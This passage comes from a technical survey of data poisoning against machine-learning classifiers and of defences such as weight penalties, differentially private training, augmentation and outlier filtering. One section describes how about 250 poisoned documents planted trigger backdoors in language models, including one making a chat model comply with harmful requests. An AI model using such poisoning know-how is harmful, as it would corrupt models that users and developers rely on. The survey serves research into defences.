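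Accuracy can fall below chance because the network learns consistent mistakes from the altered images. Suppose the adversary alters pictures of dogs so that a network trained on clean data classifies them as cats. The changes contain patterns that networks associate with cats, but the label is still "dog", so a new network learns to associate those patterns with dogs. It then labels clean pictures of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each altered image the label that the original network had assigned to it. A network trained with these incorrect labels reached 75.7% accuracy on clean test images.

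On ImageNet, altering the images of each class to resemble another chosen class reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 1.45%. The method is intended for companies that want to publish their users' photographs without letting others train on them. A company can alter every photograph it releases, but anyone who also has unaltered photographs can largely avoid the loss of accuracy. The table compares training on clean images alone with training on the same clean images plus altered versions of all the rest.

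| Share of images left clean | CIFAR-10, clean images only | CIFAR-10, with altered images | ImageNet, clean images only | ImageNet, with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.3% | 85.3% | 45.2% | 47.8% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.2% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| 80% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 64.7% | 64.0% |

Altering an image in this way does about as much harm as deleting it. When 10% of the images were clean, the altered ones even helped slightly. A likely reason is that the network learns patterns from the clean images that work on test data, and the altered images conflict little with those patterns because their visible content still matches their labels.

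Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they adapted their 2022 attack to alter existing CIFAR-10 images. ResNet-18's accuracy was 93.2% with 20% of the images altered and 85.8% with 80% altered, but fell to 16.7% when all of them were altered.

Fowl and colleagues' method is a poor choice for an adversary who can alter only a small share of the training images. Altering 20% of the CIFAR-10 images lowered their network's accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas the metagradient attack lowered accuracy by 14 points by altering 2.5%, though with larger changes and a different training procedure. Adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand small changes to its inputs, restores accuracy to 83% even when every image is altered.

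### Random label errors

Networks tolerate many wrong labels. In the 2022 experiments, adding 3% of ordinary images with wrong labels lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 0.45 points. Lu and colleagues then added as many wrongly labelled MNIST images as there were clean ones. The fully connected network lost 0.1 points and the convolutional network lost 0.07.

This is less strange than it sounds if the wrong labels are spread over many classes. Suppose 1,000 images of the digit 3 have the correct label and another 1,000 have random wrong ones. Each of the other nine digits then gets about 111 of the wrong labels, so "3" still leads any rival by nine to one. If the wrong labels were all "8", the two would tie. (In the 3% experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced each digit y with 10 − y, which turns every false 3 into a 7. With equal numbers of clean and false images, that rule would also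 produce a tie, and so small a loss would be hard to explain. They presumably spread the labels more widely in that test.)

Other flexible classifiers can be just as tolerant. In Khan and Abusaqer's tests, which included no neural networks, random forests lost less than a point even with 20% of the labels wrong.

The same forests were easy to fool with consistent false examples. Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square in the corner of 5% to 20% of the training images and labelled all of those images as one class. The forests then assigned that class to at least 99% of test images with the square, while their accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. A classifier's tolerance of scattered errors is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate errors coordinated by an adversary.

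### Whether the number or the fraction matters

For learners that minimise training errors, the limits on the harm depend on the fraction of bad points. Gradient cancelling also requires a minimum fraction of false points, because their gradients have to balance the average gradient of the clean data. If this holds for networks in general, an adversary needs more false points as the training set grows.

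Larger training sets may be safer when the fraction of false images is the same. Lu and colleagues ran two older attacks on classifiers that distinguish 1s from 7s, using training sets of different sizes in which 3% of the images were false. The attacks did less harm to classifiers trained on larger sets. This may be because classifiers trained on few examples are less stable to begin with. It may also be because these attacks make false images one at a time and coordinate large numbers of them badly, in which case a better attack might not weaken as the training set grows.

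The number of bad examples can matter more than the fraction when an attacker wants to plant a trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each bad example was a document that began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

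The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues got similar results when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also found that the number of false examples mattered more than the fraction when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

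These attacks did not lower the models' general accuracy, and Souly and colleagues designed them not to. The finding that 250 documents are enough for such an attack therefore doesn't mean that 250 documents could make a large model worse at its ordinary tasks.

The two kinds of attack may scale differently because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them provides almost no examples of what should follow it. Every additional picture of a cat, however, is evidence against a false rule about cats. Clean text still has some effect on triggers, since the switch to German slowly weakened when training continued on clean documents alone. By the same reasoning, a fixed number of false points could do lasting harm to predictions about rare cases if new data contain few examples of those cases.

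To test this for overall accuracy, researchers would have to keep the number of false points fixed, enlarge the clean training set and make a new attack for each size. Souly and colleagues did this for triggers, but Lu and colleagues kept the fraction of false points fixed when they compared training-set sizes. Results for image networks also may not apply to language models, which are trained in several stages on different data. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that an adversary could attack at any of these stages, and that systematic research on poisoning language models is still limited.

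## Regularisers and limits on each example's influence

A single false point can ruin a linear classifier if nothing limits its influence on the weights. A learner can limit every example's influence without knowing which examples are false. This also helps against deletion, because losing an example that had little influence does little harm. Regularisers, which penalise or prevent extreme fits, are the oldest way to limit influence.

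### How far k examples can move the weights

The most common regulariser is a penalty on large weights. The learner minimises

F(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the loss ℓ is convex and its gradient is never longer than L. With hinge or logistic loss, an example's gradient is at most as long as its feature vector, so scaling every feature vector to a length of at most 1 gives L = 1.

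An adversary now deletes a set S of k examples, and the learner keeps the factor 1/n. Let ŵ be the minimum before the deletion and w′ the minimum after it. The gradient of F is zero at ŵ, so the gradient of the new objective at ŵ consists only of the missing terms,

−(1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(ŵ; zᵢ), summed over S,

and its length is at most kL/n. Because of the penalty, the gradient of the new objective grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from w′. The remaining losses are convex, so they can only make it grow faster. The distance between the two minima is therefore at most

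‖ŵ − w′‖ ≤ kL/(λn).

If the adversary replaces the k examples, the gradient at ŵ has k missing terms and k new ones, and the limit doubles to 2kL/(λn). Insertion alone gives the same limit as deletion alone. (If the learner divides by n − k after a deletion, the penalty counts for slightly less against each example, and the limit for deletion becomes 2kL/(λ(n − k)).)

With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, λn is 100. If a test point's feature vector has length at most 1, its score w·x changes by no more than the distance the weights move, so its prediction stays the same if the score is further from zero than that distance. The table also gives the confidence that such a score corresponds to in logistic regression.

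| Examples affected | Safe score, deletion | Safe score, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | above 0.1 (52.5% confidence) | above 0.2 (55.0%) |
| 100 (1%) | above 1 (73.1%) | above 2 (88.1%) |

These limits hold for all test points at once, so deleting any 100 examples lowers accuracy by at most the share of test points that the classifier gets right with a score of 1 or less.

The guarantee no longer covers any prediction once 528 examples are deleted or 264 are replaced, because the penalty also keeps the scores small. At the minimum, λ‖ŵ‖² equals the average of t/(1 + eᵗ) over the training set, where t is an example's label times its score. That expression never exceeds about 0.278, so neither the length of the weight vector nor any score can exceed √(0.278/0.01) ≈ 5.3.

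A penalty may not help if the size of the features is unlimited. In the earlier example of 100 clean points and one false point at x = 1000, the penalty has zero slope at w = 0, so the sign of the fitted weight still depends only on the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is −900. Every clean point stays misclassified for any λ. Scaling long feature vectors down to length 1 shrinks the false point's contribution to the sum from −1,000 to −1. The sum is then positive, and the clean points are classified correctly.

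The penalty worsens the fit to true examples. The penalised learner's average training loss exceeds that of any other weight vector u by at most (λ/2)‖u‖². If the classes have a margin of γ, a vector of length 1/γ fits all the data with no hinge loss, so the learner's average hinge loss is at most λ/(2γ²). For λ = 0.01, this bound is 0.02 with a margin of 0.5 and 0.5 with a margin of 0.1. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the training error is at most 2% in the first case and 50% in the second. A stronger penalty makes the weights more stable but raises the bound in the same proportion.

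### The dispute over weight penalties

Experiments with weight penalties have given conflicting results. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues reported in 2015 that linear classifiers with several kinds of penalty were all very vulnerable to carefully made false points, although a penalty on squared weights did slightly better than the others. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020) traces that result to the choice of the penalty's strength, λ. The earlier experiments had fixed λ at a value that suited clean data, regardless of how many false points the adversary added.

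In the newer design, the learner has a small set of trusted examples and picks the penalty that gives the lowest loss on them. The adversary knows those examples and the learner's rule for choosing the penalty, and adjusts the false points' features to maximise that loss. The false points carry flipped labels, and their features must stay within the normal range. After each partial training run, the method works backwards through the run to compute the gradient of the trusted loss with respect to the false points' pixels and the penalty. It then takes gradient steps that change the pixels to raise the loss and the penalty to lower it.

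*Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) gives a short version for logistic regression. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) has the largest experiments. All the tasks have two classes, such as telling the digit 0 from 8 or aeroplanes from frogs.

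| | 2020 experiments | 2023 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 512 | 5,000 |
| Trusted examples | 171 | 500 or 1,000 |
| Largest share of false points | 16.6% | 35% |
| Classifiers | Logistic regression; a network with 266,433 parameters | Logistic regression; networks with 25,393 or 198,785 parameters |
| Penalty on | Squared weights | Squared or absolute weights |

The pattern was the same in all the experiments. With no penalty, a tiny one or one tuned on clean data, the test error rose steeply as the share of false points grew. In the 2020 experiments, a network with a tiny penalty reached 12% error in telling dogs from fish with 16.6% false points. A large fixed penalty kept the error nearly level under attack but made it noticeably higher when there was no attack. When the learner chose the penalty on trusted data, it chose a stronger one as the attack grew. The error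 then started as low as with the best alternatives and rose only moderately, and in the 2020 network it stopped rising at about 10% false points.

In the 2023 experiments, penalties on squared and on absolute weights worked about equally well, and both helped the networks more than they helped logistic regression. When each layer of a network had its own penalty, the penalties on later layers grew fastest, which suggests that the attack had most of its effect there. More trusted data did not always help. On the digits and the clothing images, the error under attack was lower with a smaller trusted set, presumably because the adversary also used that set and could fit its false points to it more closely than to new data.

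The two sides of the dispute therefore tested different defences, and a penalty tuned on clean data is the weaker one. But the defence used by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues depends on trusted examples that the adversary can't tamper with. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out parts of the training set in turn, would tune the penalty partly on false points. The 2020 experiments also used 171 trusted examples, a third of the number of training examples, and a learner might do well by training on those alone when the task is as easy as telling 0 from 8. The attack is a local search, so a better one might do more harm.

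These tests are stronger evidence than most because the adversary knew about the defence. The 2023 attack replaced clean points with false ones, but it did not choose which clean points to remove by how much harm their removal would do. None of the tests used deletion alone. The stability bound covers deletion for penalised logistic regression, but not for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

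### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A network's learner can limit each example's effect during training instead. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which its inventors designed to stop models from revealing personal data. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of B examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example separately.
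3. Shorten every gradient longer than a limit C to length C, keeping its direction.
4. Add up the gradients, then add random noise to every coordinate of the sum, with a standard deviation of σC.
5. Divide by B and move the weights a small step against the result.

Suppose a batch has 99 clean examples with gradients of length 0.5 and one false example with a gradient of length 50. Without clipping, the false example outweighs the other 99 even if their gradients all point the same way. Clipping with C = 1 shortens the false example's gradient to 1, while the clean gradients can still add up to a length of 49.5. But clipping limits each example separately, so fifty false examples whose gradients line up can still add up to a length of 50.

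Clipping alone does not limit how far the final model can move, because a small change in the weights affects every later gradient. The noise makes a probabilistic guarantee possible by spreading the outcome of training over many models. If the spread is wide compared with one example's effect, training with or without that example produces nearly the same probability distribution over models.

### What differential privacy guarantees

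A learner A is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one example and any set M of models,

P(A(D′) ∈ M) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D) ∈ M).

The probabilities come from the learner's own random noise. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this definition into a guarantee against poisoning. An adversary who changes k examples passes through k intermediate training sets, each one example away from the last, so the factor becomes e^(kε). Let err be the trained model's test error. Its expected value is the area under the curve of P(err > a) as a runs from 0 to 1. Each of those probabilities can grow by at most e^(kε), so

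expected error after the attack ≤ e^(kε) · expected error before it.

With ε = 0.1 and ten changes, the factor is e ≈ 2.72, so an error of 5% can rise to at most 13.6%. Doubling the error takes at least seven changes. The proof makes no assumption about the type of model. It applies to deletion, insertion and alteration by an adversary who knows the training set and the learner but not the noise. If the privacy guarantee covers only adding or removing an example, an alteration counts as two changes.

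The guarantee weakens quickly. The limit is 36.9% after 20 changes and above 50% after 24, which is no better than guessing between two equally common classes. After 30 changes it exceeds 100%. The same argument applied to accuracy guarantees at least e^(−kε) of the original accuracy, but this leaves a guaranteed accuracy of only 4.7% after 30 changes. With ε = 1, the limit is 36.9% after two changes and exceeds 100% after three. With ε = 8, even one change multiplies the limit by almost 3,000.

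For a given ε, the number of changes the guarantee can usefully cover does not increase with the size of the training set, so 30 changes are too many whether the set has 1,000 examples or a million. Output perturbation, one of the methods that Ma and colleagues study, trains a penalised classifier and then adds noise to its weights. Replacing one example in the logistic regression above moves the weights by at most 0.02. Noise b with a density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/0.02) gives the guarantee, because shifting the weights by 0.02 changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1 and p features, this noise changes a typical score by about 0.2·√p, which is 0.6 or 0.7 for ten features and 5.6 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The highest possible score is 5.3, so on MNIST the noise outweighs the classifier's own scores. A larger training set reduces the noise needed for the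 same ε, and a million examples instead of 10,000 would need a hundredth as much.

DP-SGD gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows an extra probability δ on the right-hand side of the definition. After k changes this adds

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

to the limit on the error. For ε = 0.1, k = 10 and δ = 0.00001, that is less than 0.02 percentage points. Choosing a single pair of ε and δ throws away information, however, since a learner satisfies many such pairs at once. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses all of them together. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this proved higher accuracy under a given number of changes than earlier calculations did for the same kind of training.

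### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners to test how tight their limit is. Their attacker knew everything except the noise, and altered features or labels without adding or deleting examples. It first picked the k examples that seemed most worth changing, then refined the changes by gradient steps averaged over many draws of the noise. On an artificial dataset of 317 points, with ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to raise the classifier's logistic loss on a chosen set of points. The average loss was 0.60 after altering ten training points, still below the 0.69 of a classifier that guesses, and 1.79 after altering every training point.

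Attacks that altered more records also worked on real data. With ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 red wine records (6.3%) substantially raised the predicted quality of a bad wine. But in all the experiments, the attacks did less harm than the theoretical limit allows. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether the limit was too loose or their attack too weak.

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) asked whether clipping and noise help even at settings too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee. They had noticed that false examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, often pointing in the opposite direction. They first tested a linear classifier trained on 10,800 images to tell dresses from coats. They added 40% as many false images and measured the accuracy lost as a share of the clean model's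 accuracy.

When Hong and colleagues randomly flipped labels, clipping gradients at 4 reduced the accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%. They also tested a stronger attack from earlier research, which consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. Against this attack, clipping at between 4 and 8 gave no benefit, and clipping at 2 raised the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Adding noise helped in neither case. Clipping each copy still leaves thousands of gradients pointing the same way, and it shortens the gradients of clean images that the false ones cause the classifier to get wrong. The researchers call these false images unrealistic, and a defender could notice thousands of copies, but the test shows that capping each example's influence is a poor defence against an adversary with many coordinated examples.

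Attacks on single predictions gave a similar contrast. Hong and colleagues' attack adds correctly labelled examples while the learner retrains an existing model. With one added example, it succeeded against 46.6% of targets in a set of purchase records. Clipping at 0.1 reduced that to 9.3%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same limit cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. Combining clipping with noise gave the same protection with a 15% loss.

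Clipping no longer stopped the attack when the attacker could add several examples. The attack on the purchase records still succeeded at least 94% of the time, though the average number of false examples it needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the classifier lost three quarters of its accuracy. These attackers knew the model, but earlier researchers had designed both attacks for ordinary training, so an attack designed for training with clipping might do better. The tests covered only the insertion of examples.

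Newer results also depend on the setting. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, a 2024 study of attacks that make a network misclassify a particular physical object, reports that differential privacy stopped its attack but greatly reduced the network's accuracy. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing defences in combination, reports a smaller loss for a language model with three billion parameters. The model was 95.8% accurate without privacy, and private training lowered that by at most 2.0 points with ε = 8 and 7.6 points with ε = 1. Private training also suppressed a hidden trigger as long as the number of false examples was small. A hidden trigger leaves ordinary accuracy intact, so this result is little evidence of how well private training preserves accuracy under an indiscriminate attack.

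*Amulet* also cites an analysis that attributes the benefit of private training to clipping alone, at privacy settings too weak to provide any certificate. Hong and colleagues' experiments with randomly flipped labels are consistent with this. For neural networks, there is therefore better evidence that clipping sometimes works than that the privacy guarantee explains why.

### Data augmentation

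Data augmentation trains the classifier on altered copies of each example, such as mirrored or slightly shifted photographs, with the label unchanged. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that augmentation can limit attacks on overall accuracy because classifiers trained on more data are more stable, though they expect it to help less against targeted attacks and hidden triggers. However, augmented copies are weaker evidence than new examples, and the learner also copies the false examples. If it augments all examples alike, the false fraction η stays the same.

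In the threshold example, augmentation reduces the worst-case loss from deletion. Deleting the ten points just above 0.5 left a gap, and a learner that counts errors could lose up to 1% in accuracy. If the learner adds copies of each remaining point, shifted at random by up to 0.01 in either direction, copies from the right spread into the gap with label 1 and copies from the left with label 0. The two are equally dense at 0.505, so that becomes the best threshold and the loss is 0.5%.

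Augmentation does not help against the relabelling attack in the same example. With the points between 0.51 and 0.52 relabelled as 0, the shifted copies leave every threshold from 0.50 to 0.52 tied, and the loss can still reach 2%. Augmentation also cannot replace a deleted example, such as a photograph of a bobsled, when the remaining data contains nothing similar to it.

A related method changes every training image, which can remove small alterations the adversary made to the pixels. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, the attack succeeded 90.1% of the time against a network with 92.0% accuracy. The table shows the effect of changing the training images first.

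| Treatment of all training images | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 90.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| Fewer brightness levels per pixel | 89.3% | 2.5% |
| JPEG compression | 83.6% | 0.1% |

The two treatments that worked both discard fine detail, so the attack probably depended on that detail. An attacker who expected compression could try to put harmful patterns into coarser features. These treatments can't restore deleted images. They also remove detail from clean images, which lowered accuracy by 8.4 points in the case of JPEG compression.

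### Adversarial training against small feature changes

Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss that any small change to its features could cause. The learner minimises

(1/n) Σ max ℓ(w; xᵢ + d, yᵢ), with the maximum over all changes d of size at most r.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum is easy to find. The worst change of length r reduces yᵢ w·xᵢ by r‖w‖, so the hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + r‖w‖). The added term r‖w‖ grows with the weights, so adversarial training acts as another penalty on them.

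Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against disguised test inputs, but it also protects against small alterations of the training features. The learner minimises the worst-case loss over all points within a distance r of each training point. Suppose the adversary has moved every training point by at most r and left the labels alone. Each original point is then among those the learner considered when finding the worst case. The classifier's average loss on the original data, which the learner never sees, is therefore no higher than the worst-case loss on the altered data, and it will be small if training makes that worst-case loss small.

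This covers an adversary who alters the whole training set, as Fowl and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83%, still more than 11 points below ordinary training on clean images. Part of that gap arises because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy even without an attack. Fowl and colleagues used an ordinarily trained network to make their alterations, so the result does not test adversarial training against an attacker who planned for it.

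The argument fails if the adversary exceeds r or changes labels. It also fails for deletion, because a missing point is not close to anything in the training set. Training uses the worst-case loss for every example, including an inserted point with a false label, which raises that point's loss and can increase its influence.

### Reweighting for the worst case

Distributionally robust training prepares for a test population that differs from the training set. Instead of the average loss, the learner minimises the highest weighted average

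max Σ qᵢ ℓ(w; zᵢ),

where the weights qᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds a set limit. If the limit is c/n, each example can count for up to c times its ordinary share. With c = 10, the learner minimises the average loss of the worst tenth of its examples.

It can help against deletion because a deletion also changes the mix of examples. Suppose a group makes up 100 of 1,000 training examples, and the adversary deletes 80 of them. The remaining 20 are 2.2% of the training set, although the group is still 10% of the population. Weighting each of them 4.6 times as heavily restores the original mix. If the limit c is at least 4.6, the worst case that the learner minimises covers this weighting, so its average loss on the reweighted examples is at most that worst-case loss. But the remaining 20 have to represent the group well, and if the adversary deletes all 100, no weighting can restore the group.

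This method is dangerous when the training set contains false examples, because they usually have high losses and the learner gives the highest losses the most weight. If 20 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels and are all among the worst 100, they make up 2% of the training set but get 20% of the weight when c = 10. Reweighting for the worst case gives badly fitted examples more influence in order to help a neglected group, while clipping gives them less. A learner that cannot rule out either deletion or insertion therefore has no obvious way to choose between the two methods. The extra weight on hard examples can also reduce accuracy on common ones when there is no attack. This case for and against reweighting is based on arithmetic rather than on experiments with an adversary, whether or not the adversary knows the method.

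### The conflict with rare examples

A limit on each example's influence also applies to true examples. In the logistic regression with λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, if only one training example has some rare feature, and it has no other features, it changes that feature's weight by about 0.005, which gives a confidence of 50.1%. Any common feature that points the other way will outweigh it. It would take about 372 such examples for the weight to reach 1.

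Differential privacy limits memorisation directly. In the earlier bobsled example, including the photograph in the training set raised the probability of a correct label from 20% to 95%. With ε = 0.1, that probability could rise to at most 22.1%. The full increase would reduce the chance of an error from 80% to 5%, a factor of 16, which requires an ε of at least 2.8. With ε = 0.1, a learner would need at least 28 similar photographs to achieve the same increase.

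An adversary would likewise need at least 28 deletions to reverse that improvement. The privacy guarantee applies equally to both changes because it does not depend on whether an example is true. *Amulet* cites a study that found this conflict in practice. Privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records, so a private model could end up more vulnerable than an ordinary one.

A small drop in accuracy under attack can thus be misleading. In the earlier example with 100 rare subpopulations, an ordinary learner's accuracy falls from 100% to 90% when the adversary deletes their only training examples. A learner that ignores single examples has 90% accuracy both before and after the deletion. Limiting influence eliminates the drop only by lowering accuracy without an attack, and accuracy after the attack is no better. The limit is worthwhile only if false examples could otherwise spoil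 predictions about common cases, as the single point at x = 1000 did.

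## Removing suspicious points before or during training

A learner can discard suspicious points instead of limiting every point's influence. Researchers call this sanitisation. It can work against insertion and alteration because the false points are in the training set, where a filter can detect them. It cannot undo a deletion, because a filter only removes points, and it can add deletions by mistakenly discarding valid points. A filter that discards 5% of a clean training set acts like an adversary allowed to delete 5% of the points. Because it looks for unusual points, it tends to discard examples that no other points in the set can replace.

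An adversary who can only insert points can make a filter remove good ones. In the ten-email spam example, suppose a filter discards any email whose number of promotional words is more than three away from its class average. The spam emails contain 4, 5, 8, 9 and 9 such words, an average of 7, so the filter keeps them all. An outsider then sends two more spam emails with 11 promotional words each, and both enter the training set correctly labelled as spam. The average rises to 8.1, so the filter discards the emails with 4 and 5 promotional words. The threshold moves to 5.5 and accuracy falls to 90%, the same as when the adversary deleted those two emails directly. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, mention that an attacker could make a filter throw out good points, but they leave this out of their experiments.

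### Distance filters and what gets past them

The simplest filters measure how far a point lies from the centre of its class. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average feature vectors of the two classes, a sphere filter keeps a point (x, y) only if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

where r_y is a radius chosen for class y. A slab filter looks only at the direction that joins the two centres, and keeps the point if

|(x − μ_y) · (μ₊ − μ₋)| ≤ s_y.

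Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, combined the two filters and asked how much damage an attack could still do. Their adversary knows the clean data and the filter, and adds ηn false points to n clean ones. The learner minimises a convex loss, such as hinge loss, with a limit on the length of the weight vector. They assume that the average loss on clean training data is close to the loss on test data, and that the filter discards no clean points. For any weight vector, the loss after the worst attack is then at most about the average loss on the clean points plus η times the highest loss on any point that the filter would accept. Suya and colleagues later used the same limit for undefended classifiers, but here the filter sets the permitted region.

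Some choices of w give a much lower limit than others, so the method searches for a good one:

1. Find the acceptable point with the highest loss under the current weights, and add it to a list.
2. Calculate the limit for the current weights, and keep it if it is the lowest so far.
3. Move the weights a small step to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that point, and start again.

After ηn rounds, the list is a complete attack. Training on the clean data plus the list gives a loss that an adversary can cause, and the lowest limit is a loss that no adversary can exceed. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the gap between the two shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so the method shows how good both the attack and the limit are on a given dataset. The guarantee applies to training loss, and extending it to test error is still an approximation.

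The table shows the results for a linear SVM. In one version of the experiment, the filter used the true class centres, which no real learner has, and in the other it estimated them from the poisoned data.

| Dataset | Clean examples | Features | True centres | Estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | At most 4% error with 30% false points | About 37% error with 30% false points |
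| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | At most 4% error with 30% false points | Error up 32 points with 30% false points |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | Error up from 12% to 23% with 3% false points | Not tested |

The highest error that the attacks produced was 4%. The proven limit on the hinge loss was just under 0.1 for both image datasets, which guarantees only that the classifier mislabels fewer than 10% of the clean training examples.

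The film reviews stayed vulnerable because most of their 89,527 features are words that have little to do with whether a review is positive. These words make ordinary reviews differ from one another without moving the class centres apart, so the filter needs a large radius to keep ordinary reviews. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the class centres are 5 apart. A typical point lies about 100 from its centre, so the radius has to be at least 100. An adversary can then place a point the full 100 away in one harmful direction. The slab filter limits distance only along the line between the centres, so it does not prevent this in other directions. For the text datasets, there was a wide gap between the proven limit and what the attack achieved, so 23% was not necessarily the worst possible error. The gap arose partly because word counts have to be whole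 numbers.

Estimating the centres from poisoned data gives the adversary another way to get past the filter. If the classes are equally large and all the false points carry the same label, a budget of 30% makes them 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of that class. They pull its centre 37.5% of the way towards themselves, which also turns the slab, so the filter accepts points it would otherwise have rejected. With a budget of 3%, the centre moves less than 6% of the way. Both image datasets remained safe with up to 5% false points.

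### Attacks that plan for the filter

Koh and colleagues then tested five common filters in the more realistic case of an adversary with a small budget. The adversary added at most 3% false points without knowing which filter the learner would use, and each filter removed 5% of every class. Two were the sphere and slab filters with estimated centres. A third discarded points with a high loss under a model trained on all the data. A fourth discarded points outside the few directions in which most of the data vary, and a fifth discarded points far from their nearest neighbours.

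Koh and colleagues' attacks raised the test error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. Attacks that ignored the filters did much less harm. Koh and colleagues placed false points close together, which makes them look normal when a filter compares neighbours. Clustering also pushes the model to fit the points more closely, which lowers their loss. Without clustering, one of the attacks could not raise the Enron error above 11% against two of the filters. The attacks also searched for harmful points only inside the region that the filters accept.

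The damage again varied between datasets. On all ten MNIST digits, the attacks raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% against the sphere filter and to 13.7% against the loss filter. They were less effective on Dogfish and on the digits 1 and 7, as the 2017 limits had suggested.

These adversaries knew the test set and the learner's exact training procedure, which gave them an advantage. When they used only the training data, their strongest attack still raised the Enron error to 19%. But the loss filter greatly reduced the damage when the adversary had planned for hinge loss and the learner used logistic loss. A filter that depends on the fitted model is harder to evade if the adversary has to guess the model.

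A stronger penalty on the weights usually increased the damage from attacks on the sphere filter, unlike in Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments. Koh and colleagues suggest that the penalised classifier could no longer fit both the false points and the clean ones. They also doubt that better detectors would solve the problem, since even with a perfect model of real data, a defender could not stop an adversary from choosing realistic points that all shift the classifier in the same direction.

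### Trimming the highest losses

The loss filter fits a model once, discards the worst-fitted points and refits. Trimmed-loss training repeats this until the set of discarded points stops changing. It tries to minimise

Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the (1 − η)n points with the lowest losses.

Neither step can raise this total, because refitting lowers the loss on the points kept, and choosing again swaps points with high losses for points with lower ones.

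If the learner could find the lowest possible trimmed total, trimming would give hinge loss the limit of 2η that it otherwise lacks. Suppose some linear classifier separates the clean data with a margin, and an adversary alters ηn of the n points. With large enough weights, that classifier has no hinge loss on the (1 − η)n untouched points, so the lowest possible trimmed total is zero. Any classifier that reaches zero fits (1 − η)n points, at most ηn of which were altered. It therefore correctly classifies at least (1 − 2η)n of the original points.

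However, finding that minimum is as hard as finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors, and the repeated refitting can stop far from it. In the earlier example with 100 clean points and one false point at x = 1000, the first fit gives the false point no loss and every clean point a loss of 1.001. Trimming one point removes a clean one, and the next fit is wrong in the same way. If the adversary relabels five of the 50 points at x = 1, the first fit keeps a weight of 1. The relabelled points then have a loss of 2 each, and trimming removes exactly those five. Trimming works well against scattered errors that leave the first fit mostly right, but it can fail when the false points control that fit.

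Removing suspicious points can also remove rare examples that are correct. For example, 1,000 emails might each have two features. The first is 1 for promotional wording and −1 for ordinary wording, and the second is 1 if the recipient has bought something from the sender and 0 otherwise.

| Emails | Features | Label | Loss after the first fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary cases | (1, 0) or (−1, 0) | Spam if promotional | 0 |
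| 15 genuine order confirmations | (1, 1) | Legitimate | 0.5 |
| 5 false examples | (1, 0) | Legitimate | 2 |

With hinge loss and a weight penalty of λ = 0.01, the first fit has weights of 1 and −1.5. It labels all 995 genuine emails correctly, so the false examples have done no harm. But a learner that allows for 20 false examples removes the 20 emails with the highest losses, which are the five false emails and all 15 order confirmations. After refitting, the second weight is zero, and the classifier labels every order confirmation as spam. The defence therefore lowers accuracy on genuine emails by 1.5 percentage points.

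### SEVER: looking for gradients that line up

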